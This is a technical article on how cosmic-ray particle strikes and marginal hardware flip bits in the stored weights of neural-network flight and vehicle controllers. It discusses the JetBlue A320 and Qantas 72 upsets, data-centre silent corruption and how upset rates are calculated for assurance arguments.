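# Assuring learned controllers against bit flips and other hardware faults

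## How a particle strike changes a stored weight

A single-event upset occurs when one particle changes the state of a memory cell or circuit without damaging the hardware. The particle is usually a cosmic ray, or a fragment from a cosmic ray's collision with the atmosphere. The usual result is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Designers of aircraft and spacecraft have dealt with upsets for about fifty years. They estimate how often upsets will occur in a piece of equipment, work out what the consequences could be, and add protection where they are bad enough.

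A learned controller is a neural network that takes in sensor values (airspeed, joint angles, camera pixels) and puts out commands for actuators such as control surfaces, motors or brakes. Training sets its behaviour by adjusting thousands to billions of stored numbers, called weights. In a conventional flight computer, an engineer can look up which variable is stored at a corrupted address and reason about the consequences. But no design document records what an individual weight is for, so it is unclear how far the established methods apply to learned controllers.

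### From cosmic ray to flipped cell

The NASA tutorial *Radiation Effects in Electronic Systems* (Pellish, 2017) traces the idea of upsets to a 1962 paper by Wallmark and Marcus on how small semiconductor devices could get. The first reports of upsets in a satellite came in 1975. In 1978, May and Woods described upsets on the ground, in memory chips whose packaging contained traces of uranium and thorium. A year later, Ziegler and Lanford reported that cosmic rays cause them at ground level too.

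Galactic cosmic rays are about 90% protons (hydrogen nuclei), 9% helium nuclei and 1% heavier nuclei, according to Xapsos's NASA lecture slides, *The Single Event Effects Environment of Space*. They hit satellites directly, as do protons from the Sun and protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft are mostly hit by neutrons and other particles produced when cosmic rays collide with air molecules.

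A neutron that reaches a memory chip in an aircraft at cruising altitude will most likely pass straight through, because it has no electric charge. Occasionally, one hits a nucleus in the silicon crystal and releases secondary particles, which is the first step described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Single Event Effects in High Altitude Aerospace Sensor Applications*. Protons also act mostly through nuclear reactions, though Pellish notes that slow ones can act directly. Heavy ions leave charge along their whole path without needing a nuclear collision. Slow neutrons can also react with boron-10, an isotope present in many semiconductor devices, according to *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021), a bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator.

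The charged fragment knocks electrons loose from the silicon atoms along its track. Engineers express its power to do so as linear energy transfer, the energy it loses per unit of path, and they multiply this by the length of the path through the sensitive part of the cell to get the charge:

charge = constant × linear energy transfer × path length

In silicon, a particle with a linear energy transfer of 97 MeV·cm²/mg leaves one picocoulomb of charge per micrometre of its track (Sandia National Laboratories, 2008). Fragments from proton reactions usually stay below 15 MeV·cm²/mg, according to Pellish. A fragment at that level leaves about 0.15 picocoulombs, or roughly a million electrons, per micrometre.

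Not all of this charge reaches the circuit. Some of the electrons recombine with the atoms they came from, and the electric field inside a nearby transistor sweeps others onto the node that holds the bit. Buchner (2022), in *Fundamental Mechanisms of Non-Destructive SEEs*, divides the event into charge generation, charge collection and circuit response. It isn't clear until the third step whether the bit keeps its value.

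The effect of a strike depends on the type of memory cell. Static RAM, the fast memory on processor chips, stores each bit in two inverters wired in a loop, so that each holds the other's state. A strike shifts the voltage of one node, and a transistor that is still switched on supplies current to pull it back. If the collected charge stays below a threshold, called the critical charge, the voltage recovers. Above the threshold, the second inverter switches and drives the first into the new state, and the loop then holds the wrong value just as stably. Dynamic RAM stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. A strike only has to shift that charge far enough for the next read to be wrong, and the memory's routine refresh then restores the wrong value to full strength. The strike doesn't damage the transistors in either case, so normal operation resumes after detection and correction, which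 is why IEEE's *Single Event Upset* classes upsets as soft errors.

Lowering a node's capacitance or voltage lowers its critical charge, and both have dropped as chips have shrunk. For example, a node of one femtofarad at one volt holds one femtocoulomb, while the fragment above leaves about 150 femtocoulombs per micrometre. EASA says aircraft electronics are becoming more susceptible because circuit components are shrinking. But a smaller cell is also less likely to be hit, so engineers have to measure the upset rate per bit rather than infer it from critical charge alone.

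### Upsets, interrupts and permanent faults

One particle can flip several bits, because its charge can spread over neighbouring cells. It matters whether the flips fall in the same word (a group of bits that the memory reads together), since the common protective codes can repair one flipped bit per word but not two. *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses "multiple-bit upset" for any event that upsets more than one bit in a single measurement, even when the flips fall in different words. SPENVIS, an online system for space-environment calculations, calls this broad category "multiple-cell upset" and has a separate term for several flips in the same word.

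Larger groups of errors come from strikes on the circuitry around the cells. When LaBel, Moran and colleagues irradiated older dynamic RAM chips, they saw a single ion cause errors in part or all of a row or column of addresses, though they saw no multiple upsets inside a single data structure. A row can hold thousands of bits, so such an event in a chip full of weights would corrupt a block of them at once.

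A single-event functional interrupt is a loss of normal operation after a strike disturbs a control register or a clock. Mutuel describes the outcome as a burst of errors or a long loss of function, which ends with a reset, a power cycle or a reload of the register. Until the restart is complete, a controller sends no commands or meaningless ones. Latch-up, which is worse, is a short circuit that lasts until somebody cuts the power or the device burns out. It can happen when a particle switches on one of a pair of unintended transistors formed by the chip's layers, and the pair then keeps itself on. Irradiation can also leave stuck bits, which are cells that no longer accept a new value, so reloading the weights does not fix them. LaBel and colleagues found stuck bits in the same memory tests.

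Of these, EASA regards single and multiple-bit upsets as the largest potential threat to aircraft systems, in a definition that Mutuel quotes. They also leave the least trace. EASA warns in its bulletin that an effect may go unnoticed, and that a later test may not reproduce a malfunction the crew reported, leaving the entry "no fault found" in the technical log.

Bits also flip for reasons other than radiation. Designers sometimes lower a memory's supply voltage to save energy, and the weakest cells then fail to hold or return their values. Transistors drift with age, and flash memory slowly loses the charge that stores its data. Manufacturing leaves some cells and arithmetic circuits marginal, so they pass factory tests but fail at certain temperatures or with certain data. These faults tend to recur in the same place, whereas cosmic rays can strike anywhere. A test that flips bits at random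 therefore simulates radiation fairly well but simulates a defective chip poorly.

### Where the weights sit, and how long a fault lasts

A small controller might have 10 sensor inputs, two layers of 64 units each and 4 commands as output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This controller has 4,992 weights and 132 biases, or about 164,000 bits at 32 bits per number. A controller built on a large vision or language model has billions of weights, but they take much the same path through the computer.

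The permanent copy of the weights is in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. At start-up the computer copies the weights into main memory, normally dynamic RAM. The processor or accelerator chip then fetches them block by block into on-chip buffers of static RAM, and from there into registers next to the arithmetic units, which multiply and add. A network as small as the one above takes about 20 kilobytes and may stay in on-chip memory for the whole flight.

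Several copies of each weight exist at any moment, and how long a fault lasts depends on which copy the particle hits. A flip in a buffer disappears when the next block of weights arrives, which may be less than a millisecond later. If the network stays on the chip permanently, the flip stays too. A flip in main memory corrupts every block that the chip fetches from that address until the weights are reloaded. A flip in flash survives even a restart, because the restart copies the damaged value back into main memory. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024), a survey of neural networks on board satellites, notes more generally that flips may persist until the memory is overwritten.

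A control program computes values such as altitude error and motor speed many times a second, and each new value overwrites the old one along with any bit flip in it. But the program writes the network's weights only once and then just reads them, so a weight fault, meaning a bit flip in a stored network parameter, affects every later computation that uses the parameter. In a control loop that runs 100 times a second, one hour of flight includes 360,000 computations with the wrong number. Conventional controllers also have constants, such as gains and limits, but only a few, and an engineer can state the permitted range of each.

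A transient computing fault is an error in an intermediate value or in the result of an arithmetic operation. A particle that strikes logic circuitry instead of memory produces a voltage pulse lasting on the order of 500 picoseconds, according to EEJournal (2010). Most pulses have no effect. Mutuel lists three reasons: the affected signal path may not matter to the current operation, the pulse may arrive outside the brief window in which a storage element takes in a value, or later gates may damp it. A pulse that does get through corrupts one product or sum, but the next pass through the network uses new sensor values and intact weights.

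A transient fault usually passes, but it can linger in controllers that carry values from one step to the next, such as a recurrent network with an internal memory or a filter that averages past readings. Its effects can also persist in the vehicle's physical state. One wrong command to a drone's motors lasts a hundredth of a second, but it leaves the drone tilted, and the following commands have to correct the tilt.

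A persistent fault may not have an immediate effect. The network multiplies each weight by an input, so a corrupted weight contributes nothing while its input is zero. It can have no effect during a calm cruise, then change the output in the first strong gust, when the unit that feeds it becomes active. When a computer produces a wrong result and no check reports it, engineers call this silent data corruption. Weight faults can easily cause it because a network with a damaged weight still runs on time and produces numbers that look like commands.

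### What one flipped bit does to a number

The damage depends on which bit flips and on the format in which the computer stores the weight. The 32-bit floating-point format splits a number into one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

Lange and colleagues illustrate the danger with the value 12.38249. Its stored exponent is 130, so the number is about 1.5478 × 2³. One of the exponent bits stands for 32, and in this number it is 0. If it flips to 1, the stored exponent rises from 130 to 162, the number grows by a factor of 2³², and 12.38249 becomes about 53 billion. Other flips in the same number give very different results:

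| Bit that flips in 12.38249 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | differs by about 0.000001 |
| Highest fraction bit | 8.38249 |
| Sign bit | −12.38249 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 24.76498 |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | about 53 billion |
| Highest exponent bit | practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻³⁸) |

The last row is particular to this example and a little misleading, because trained weights are mostly much smaller than 12. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number below 2 in magnitude, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which swamps the other terms in any sum that includes it. So in an ordinary weight, flipping one particular bit ruins the value, flipping any of a few others causes a serious error, and flipping most of the 23 fraction bits hardly matters.

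Many embedded controllers use quantised weights instead, which are small integers that share a scale factor. In the common 8-bit version (INT8), the stored integer runs from −128 to 127, and the real weight is the integer times the scale. The lower seven bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit stands for −128, so one flip changes the integer by at most 128. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, which makes each step about 0.004. The computer stores a weight of 0.05 as 13. If the top bit flips, 13 becomes −115 and the weight becomes −0.45. The error is large, but the new weight is no bigger in magnitude than weights already in the layer, and no flip could produce a value near 10³⁷. How much this helps a network's accuracy has to be measured.

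The bound covers only the integer weights. The scale factor is often a 32-bit floating-point number, and a flip in its exponent rescales every weight that shares it, perhaps a whole layer. Biases are commonly stored as 32-bit integers, where a flip can change the value by two billion steps. Scale factors and biases are few, so a random particle seldom hits them, but hits there do the most damage. Calculating the number of bits as eight times the number of weights leaves them out.

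### Basic protections and the assurance argument

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits with each word, which the memory hardware uses to find and repair a limited number of flips. A common version repairs one flip per word and detects two. Scrubbing means reading through the memory at intervals and correcting or reloading it, to fix one flip before a second occurs in the same word.

In voting, the system stores data or runs a computation several times and takes the majority result. An aircraft engineer's account from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) describes software that kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, and restored a corrupted copy from the other two. The team had first identified the critical data through a hazard analysis, but nobody starts with a list of the critical weights in a network.

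An assurance argument is a written case that a system is safe enough for its use, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims that support it, and evidence under each. Part of an appendix in NASA's *Avionics Radiation Hardness Assurance (RHA) Guidelines* (Hodson, Pellish and colleagues, 2021) covers Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw these arguments as diagrams. For bit flips in a learned controller, the supporting claims would have to cover how often weights flip, how many flips noticeably change the commands, how many of those changes endanger the vehicle, and how many the protections catch in time.

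## What incidents in flight and records of computer fleets show

Records from airliners, spacecraft and data centres in service are the most direct evidence of how often bits flip and what harm follows. Very few involve a learned controller, so they are mainly useful for showing how engineers diagnose a suspected flip and how sure they can be of the diagnosis.

### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

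On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the text of US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) file ENG26LA004 on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site. The crew diverted to Tampa.

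*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the event lasted 4 to 5 seconds, after which the autopilot corrected the flight path, and that it "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which command the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down.

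Some press accounts described a much longer fall. The Independent's *Turbulence on New Jersey-bound flight that sent 15 people to hospital* reported that the aircraft fell thousands of feet without warning. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, Daniels (2025) reproduced a message quoting a website's figures of 14,500 feet in five minutes and 12,200 feet in the next five. In the same thread, Sieker (2025) pointed to the BEA notice and suggested that the crew had started the long descent themselves, to prepare for landing. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) calls that descent precautionary. "Free fall" overstates even the upset as a whole, since a freely falling object drops about 400 feet in five seconds. But people hit the ceiling, so the cabin must briefly have accelerated downwards faster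 than free fall.

Data from the flight recorder ruled out turbulence. According to New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (2026), the forces on the passengers matched a movement of the elevators, so something on board had commanded the dive while the autopilot was flying. The airline's report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2. Technicians used the recorder data to trace the dive to that unit and replaced it. Engineers at Thales, which made both ELACs, then examined them and found no physical damage, according to New York magazine.

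In the magazine's reconstruction, a neutron flipped a bit in one ELAC. The computer then calculated that the aircraft's angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high and pushed the nose down, as it would to prevent a stall. The other ELAC took over within seconds. This is a journalist's account of the manufacturer's theory, which the NTSB has not confirmed. If the theory is right, the backup worked, but 22 people were hurt in the few seconds before it took over.

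### The recall

On 28 November, four weeks after the flight, Airbus issued an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), telling airlines to remove software version L104 from a computer model called ELAC B before the next flight and go back to the previous version, L103+. Earlier versions did not have the problem. The European regulator, EASA, made the change compulsory the same day in *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025). In July 2026, EASA replaced that directive with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the requirement and repeats the worst case, an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure.

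*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) gave the figure that most reports repeated, a rough count of about 6,000 jets that might need the fix. The number that needed it was probably smaller in some countries than the headlines implied. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aeroplanes on the US register but estimates that only about 550 might need work, at three hours' labour each. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, the space-weather article cited earlier.

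The repair was quick because airlines could go back to an earlier software version that had been in service for years. The operator of a learned controller could also reload an older set of weights, but finding the weakness in the new set would be harder. A software team can compare two versions of a program line by line and ask what each change does, but retraining a network can change nearly all of its weights at once.

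### The dispute over the cause

Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The Air Current reported that the alert to airlines described a vulnerability "in case of exposure to solar flares".

But the aircraft would have met only the normal level of radiation for its altitude, so Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, called the word "intense" puzzling. The big solar event of that autumn came on 11 November, nearly two weeks later. Clive Dyer, who has studied radiation in aircraft electronics for decades, told Space.com in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that a cosmic ray was the more likely cause. *Single Event Upset* reaches the same conclusion, because no burst of solar protons was under way.

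Airbus's statement, taken literally, is compatible with this. Airbus wrote that its analysis of the event had revealed a weakness to solar radiation, which is a claim about the computer, not about solar activity on 30 October. Solar storms raise the upset rate, so once Airbus had found the weakness it had good reason to worry about the next storm, whatever caused the incident on flight 1230.

Both explanations assume a particle strike, but the evidence for a strike is indirect. *Single Event Upset* reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a development simulator connected to real flight computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out all but a single-event upset. This reasoning fails if the true cause was not among those considered. There is no damaged part to examine, and New York magazine reports that the flipped bit vanished from memory soon afterwards.

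The official documents are worded more cautiously. Neither EASA's directive nor the FAA's contains the word "radiation". Both list a malfunction of the ELAC as a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB file describes the design of the ELAC's software in similar terms.

In the mailing-list thread, Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, asked why a software update would make a computer more sensitive to radiation, and suggested two possible answers (Ladkin, 2025). The L104 units might contain different hardware, or the new software might move the elevators in response to an internal state that the old software ignored and that a bit flip could create. The alert to operators supports the second explanation, because on some aircraft mechanics could fix the problem by loading the older software into the same computer. Thales told Reuters that the function in question ran on software outside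 its responsibility (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*).

Dewi Daniels, the engineer behind the triple-copy software described earlier, offers a more specific theory in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). He suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that its critical data had no protective copies, though he says this is a guess. He also infers that upsets must be fairly common, since the accident came so soon after the update. But one event is weak evidence for that, and an ordinary software bug would also produce an early failure.

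Ladkin doubts that neutrons are the main cause of upsets at altitude. He recalls an old beam experiment in which the bits of a dynamic RAM chip flipped mostly in one direction, and argues that an uncharged particle should flip them equally in both. The objection seems weak. The charged fragments cause the flips, and a memory cell that holds charge responds to them differently from an empty one, so we should expect more flips in one direction than the other.

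Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales on a different theory. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot glitch during ELAC switchovers, and their lawyers point out that French experts did not list radiation as a likely cause. The BEA notice gives them little support, because it contains preliminary information from the US authorities and a switchover could have either caused the dive or been the backup's response to a faulty command.

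The NTSB still listed its investigation as ongoing in late August 2026, ten months after the flight. By then the investigators had brought in Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German maker of inertial sensors, as a technical adviser (NTSB Reports has the full list), which suggests that they were looking beyond the ELACs.

### Qantas flight 72

A longer investigation might not settle the cause either. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating Qantas flight 72 dived twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth*, in December 2011.

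The A330 has three air data inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's motion and the air around it. One of them began to send brief, false spikes in its data, including its angle of attack readings. Some spikes were correct numbers with the wrong label, so the flight computers received an altitude as if it were an angle.

The flight computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2, and checked each against the median of all three. If one differed too much from the median, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data. The filter handled a single spike, but if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers used the false angle in their calculation. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

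Nobody established why the unit started sending spikes. *Single Event Upset* states that the ATSB considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, but Dyer, who advised the inquiry, told Space.com that the bureau left the question open. Dyer's account is closer to the ATSB's published conclusion that there was insufficient evidence to determine whether a particle was involved.

The case for a particle rested mostly on the investigators' finding that software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference were each unlikely causes. Tests on the unit did not reproduce the fault. However, the same unit had behaved the same way on a flight in 2006, and the ATSB knew of only three such cases in 128 million hours of operation across all units of that type. Random particle strikes would be unlikely to affect the same unit twice. The ATSB's best explanation was that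 the unit had a marginal hardware weakness and that a rare event triggered the fault. The trigger could have been a particle, but nothing in the unit recorded one.

Learned controllers also receive sensor data through filters of this kind, so a flip in a sensor unit can reach a controller whose own memory is intact. Protecting the network's weights does not prevent this.

### A spacecraft flip that engineers did find

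Diagnosis is much easier when the flip is still in memory. On 22 April 2010, the space probe Voyager 2 began to send science data that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could not decode. They switched the probe to sending only data on its own health, then had it transmit the full memory of the computer that formats its data, and found that one bit had changed from 0 to 1. The engineers made the same change in a computer on the ground, got the same garbled format, and reset the bit on the probe in May.

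The Voyager case is a good model for a weight fault because the error lasted for weeks, until somebody restored the original value. The engineers could compare the memory with its intended contents and repeat the flip to test whether it caused the error. But a memory readout shows only which bit changed, not whether a cosmic ray or an ageing memory cell changed it.

The engineers also knew to look for a fault because the data were unreadable. A damaged weight may cause no such obvious symptom, in which case nobody would think to read out the memory.

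### Defective processors in data centres

The largest service records come from data centres, whose operators monitor hundreds of thousands of processors. Radiation causes only some of the faults they find. Marginal cores, which are processing units with one of the manufacturing weaknesses mentioned earlier, are a more troublesome source of silent data corruption.

Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files at Facebook to a single processor core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, though it got other calculations of the same kind right. A program used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it.

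*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) covered tests of more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 caused silent corruption. These are proportions of defective chips, and they can't be converted into flips per bit per hour because a defective core may fail thousands of times a day on one calculation and never on another.

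*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on a cluster of up to 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most large neural networks. Meta attributed six of the interruptions to silent data corruption. If the whole cluster ran throughout, that is about one detected case per 400 GPU-years.

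New York magazine cites a far higher figure, one flipped bit per GPU every 3.2 years, from an unnamed study. At that rate, a cluster of Meta's size would have about 14 flips a day. The two figures needn't conflict, because most flips never interrupt anything. Error-correcting memory repairs many of them, and others land in data that no longer matters. Meta's count also leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

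Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran the same training on machines known to produce silent errors and on healthy ones. The errors in individual computations were mostly small, but the two sets of weights gradually drifted apart. A controller with fixed weights would not accumulate errors in this way, though it would keep repeating any error that a defective core made for a given input.

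Data-centre records are a poor guide to particle strikes in flight, because the neutron flux on the ground is far lower than at cruising altitude. They are more relevant to marginal cores, which are a manufacturing problem, and there is no obvious reason why the chips in aircraft or robots would be free of them. One defective processor in a few thousand is a high proportion for safety-critical equipment, and a calculation based only on radiation leaves it out. Data centres can find these cores by giving many machines the same problem and removing those with the wrong answer, but a vehicle with a single controller has no other machine to compare with.

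### Learned controllers that have flown

Few learned controllers have flown, and most of those flew only for short periods. In late October 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg used a neural network to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, to a chosen orientation in orbit. They had trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and is scored on the results. The manoeuvre took place during one radio pass of about nine minutes.

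Aircraft tests have lasted longer. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for research, for more than 17 hours in total. Safety pilots on board could take over.

Tests of this length reveal very little about rare faults. Suppose that dangerous faults occur at random, at a rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then

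P(no fault) = e^(−rT)

The probability of seeing no dangerous faults in *T* hours, if they occur at a rate of *r* per hour, falls below 5% when *rT* is greater than about 3. A test without a dangerous fault therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*T*. For a 17-hour test, the limit is 0.18 per hour, or about one dangerous fault every six hours. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure.

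A successful flight also doesn't show that every bit kept its value, because a controller could land the aircraft without incident even with several slightly damaged weights. To detect the damage, operators would have to compare the weights in memory with the original copy after the flight, before a restart reloads them and erases the evidence. This check is in one respect easier for networks than for conventional software, because a network's weights should be identical before and after a flight.

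The operators would also need to know how many flips the error-correcting memory had repaired. The landing-gear software that Daniels worked on for the Airbus A380 already keeps a similar count, storing in permanent memory the number of data corruptions it has found. But more than twenty years after that project began, Daniels still writes that it would be interesting to know how often upsets occur in practice.

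## How engineers calculate upset rates, and what the sum gives for a learned controller

Few aircraft count their own upsets, so engineers calculate the rate. They multiply three numbers:

upsets per hour = particle flux × upset cross-section per bit × number of bits

The flux is the number of particles that cross one square centimetre in an hour. The upset cross-section is a measured sensitivity, equal to the upsets per bit divided by the number of particles per square centimetre in the exposure that caused them. It has units of area. A typical value for static RAM is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit, or five millionths of a square micrometre. That is far smaller than the memory cell, because most neutrons pass through the cell without hitting a nucleus.

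Dyer (2018) and three colleagues worked through an extreme case in *Extreme Atmospheric Radiation Environments & Single Event Effects*. On 23 February 1956, the Sun produced the largest radiation storm that ground instruments have recorded. By their estimate, 5.8 million neutrons and 510,000 protons an hour crossed each square centimetre at 40,000 feet (about 12,000 metres) near the pole. For one gigabyte of static RAM, which is 8 billion bits, the sum is

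(5.8 × 10⁶ + 0.51 × 10⁶) × 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 2,520 upsets per hour

### Where the flux comes from

The flux usually comes from a model. Dyer's team uses its own, called MAIRE. It starts from the energies of the particles arriving from space and calculates which of them can get through the Earth's magnetic field at a given place. It then finds how many secondary particles they produce at each altitude from a table that the team built by simulating collisions with air. Engineers usually count only neutrons above 10 MeV, because the cross-section is often roughly constant above that energy and drops quickly below it.

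The flux is hundreds of times higher at an altitude of 10 to 12 kilometres than at sea level, according to *when solar radiation grounds our planes*, an article from ANSTO, Australia's nuclear research organisation. In Dyer's figures for the 1956 storm, the flux near the pole is about 16 times as high at 40,000 feet as at 20,000 feet, so descending would have greatly reduced an aircraft's exposure.

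Latitude matters because the magnetic field turns away slower particles, most effectively near the equator. Physicists describe this shielding by the cut-off rigidity, which *Radiation doses during extreme solar energetic particle events* (Dalla, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) defines as the lowest momentum per unit charge that lets a particle reach a location. In quiet conditions, the radiation at flight altitude increases about fivefold from the equator to 60 degrees of latitude and then levels off. Solar particles mostly have less energy than cosmic rays, so the field stops more of them and location matters more in a storm. At 40,000 feet in 1956, Dyer's flux is 18 times higher near the pole than at the latitude of London. Between storms, an active Sun slightly lowers the upset rate by keeping some cosmic rays out of the inner solar system.

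Estimates for storms are less certain than those for quiet days. In 1956, a neutron monitor in Leeds recorded an increase of 4,581%, while the model gives only 2,372%. Early in a storm, the particles arrive mostly from one direction, and Leeds happened to be well placed to receive them. Dyer's team multiplied its fluxes by 1.9 to match the reading, and noted that fluxes may have been even higher elsewhere.

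Engineers use the same method for spacecraft, but they have to allow for heavy ions. An ion's chance of flipping a bit depends on its linear energy transfer, so they measure the cross-section at several values, multiply each cross-section by the flux of ions at that value, and add the products. For example, Texas Instruments (2026) calculated event rates for one of its chips using CREME96, a common model of the particles in orbit. The company calculated rates for the International Space Station's orbit and for geostationary orbit, assuming 2.54 millimetres of aluminium shielding and the worst week of solar activity. European space projects follow the ECSS engineering standards for such calculations, and NASA describes its practice in the radiation guidelines cited earlier.

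The number of protons trapped in the radiation belts changes over short periods, so a fixed orbital average can be misleading. *SEU Rate Calculation Using In-Flight Proton Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the upset rate from the protons that the spacecraft counts in flight.

### Where the cross-section comes from

Engineers measure the cross-section in accelerator tests. They write a known pattern into a memory chip, put the chip in a beam and count the bits that change. If a chip with 4 million bits shows 200 flips after a billion neutrons have crossed each square centimetre, its cross-section is 200 / (10⁹ × 4 × 10⁶), or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. Chance alone makes a count of 200 uncertain by about 7%.

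ChipIR in the UK, TRIUMF in Canada and Los Alamos in the US have beams whose mix of neutron energies resembles the atmosphere's. Other laboratories test at single energies. A reference static RAM had an upset cross-section of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit at both 96 and 293 MeV, with an uncertainty of about a quarter, so Dyer's value is reasonable for this type of memory.

### The Surrey figures

The most recent rates for aircraft come from a University of Surrey study by Fan Lei, Clive Dyer and Keith Ryden, *Assessment of impacts to aviation radiation by extreme space weather events* (Journal of Space Weather and Space Climate, August 2026). The university's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) gives only a loose range, from "a few per hour to thousands". For a gigabyte of memory at 12,000 metres over the pole, the Ukrainian news site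 24tv.ua reports about four errors an hour in quiet conditions and 4,000 at the peak of the 1956 storm.

The researchers' own material supports both numbers. *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, a set of slides by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, lists 4,176 upsets per gigabyte per hour for a storm the size of the one in 1956. Their earlier poster, *The Importance Of Single Event Effects For Atmospheric Radiation Scales, Alerts & Actions*, puts the 1956 peak at 1,000 times the normal background, which makes the quiet rate about 4.2 upsets per gigabyte per hour. The new storm figure is two-thirds higher than the 2,520 from 2018. The poster mentions a 2023 reconstruction of the storm's proton energies, which may explain the increase.

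But the poster also lists 35,000 upsets per *gigabit* for the same storm, which is 67 times the slides' figure when both are in the same unit. The slides' per-gigabyte figure is almost certainly right, because the 2018 sum gives 2,520 only with 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte. All the flight-altitude rates on the poster are about eight times the numbers in the slides, so somebody probably multiplied by eight instead of dividing when converting from bytes to bits.

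Flight data also provide a rough check. The slides mention a 1996 Saab experiment in which a 4-megabit static RAM had one upset every 200 flight hours, or about ten an hour per gigabyte. That is 2.5 times the calculated quiet rate, which is fairly good agreement given that the chip and routes were different.

Smaller storms are much more common than one the size of the 1956 storm, which is expected every 50 to 70 years according to the slides. During the storm of 11 November 2025, the rate may have reached about 60 errors an hour per gigabyte, according to a Met Office figure quoted in *Single Event Upset*. Tree rings and ice cores preserve traces of far larger ancient storms. 24tv.ua reports 75,000 errors an hour for the largest one in the Surrey study, which occurred around 7176 BCE. Researchers estimate the effects of these ancient storms by scaling up the 1956 event. Dalla and colleagues,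 who did this for radiation doses, warn that the particle energies may have differed and that several storms close together could have left what looks like a single trace. They estimate that such extreme storms occur about once every few thousand years.

The peak rate overstates the average over a whole flight. Benjamin Clewer of the University of Surrey told Space.com that most of the November radiation came in the first two hours (*Rare solar flare caused radiation in Earth's atmosphere to spike*). Radiation at flight altitude briefly rose to about ten times its normal level, but *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost* (Lee, 2026) reports an increase of only 43% for one transatlantic flight.

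### What the avionics standard covers

Aircraft engineers take their methods from IEC 62396, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on atmospheric radiation in avionics. The standard mentions the 1956 storm and has an advisory annex on space weather, but according to the Surrey poster, neither it nor EASA's matching guidance requires equipment to withstand a solar storm.

In proposed guidance quoted in the slides, EASA acknowledges that a solar flare could raise radiation by a factor of 300 or more. It nevertheless considers only normal levels, because it expects that operators will have some warning and can avoid high latitudes.

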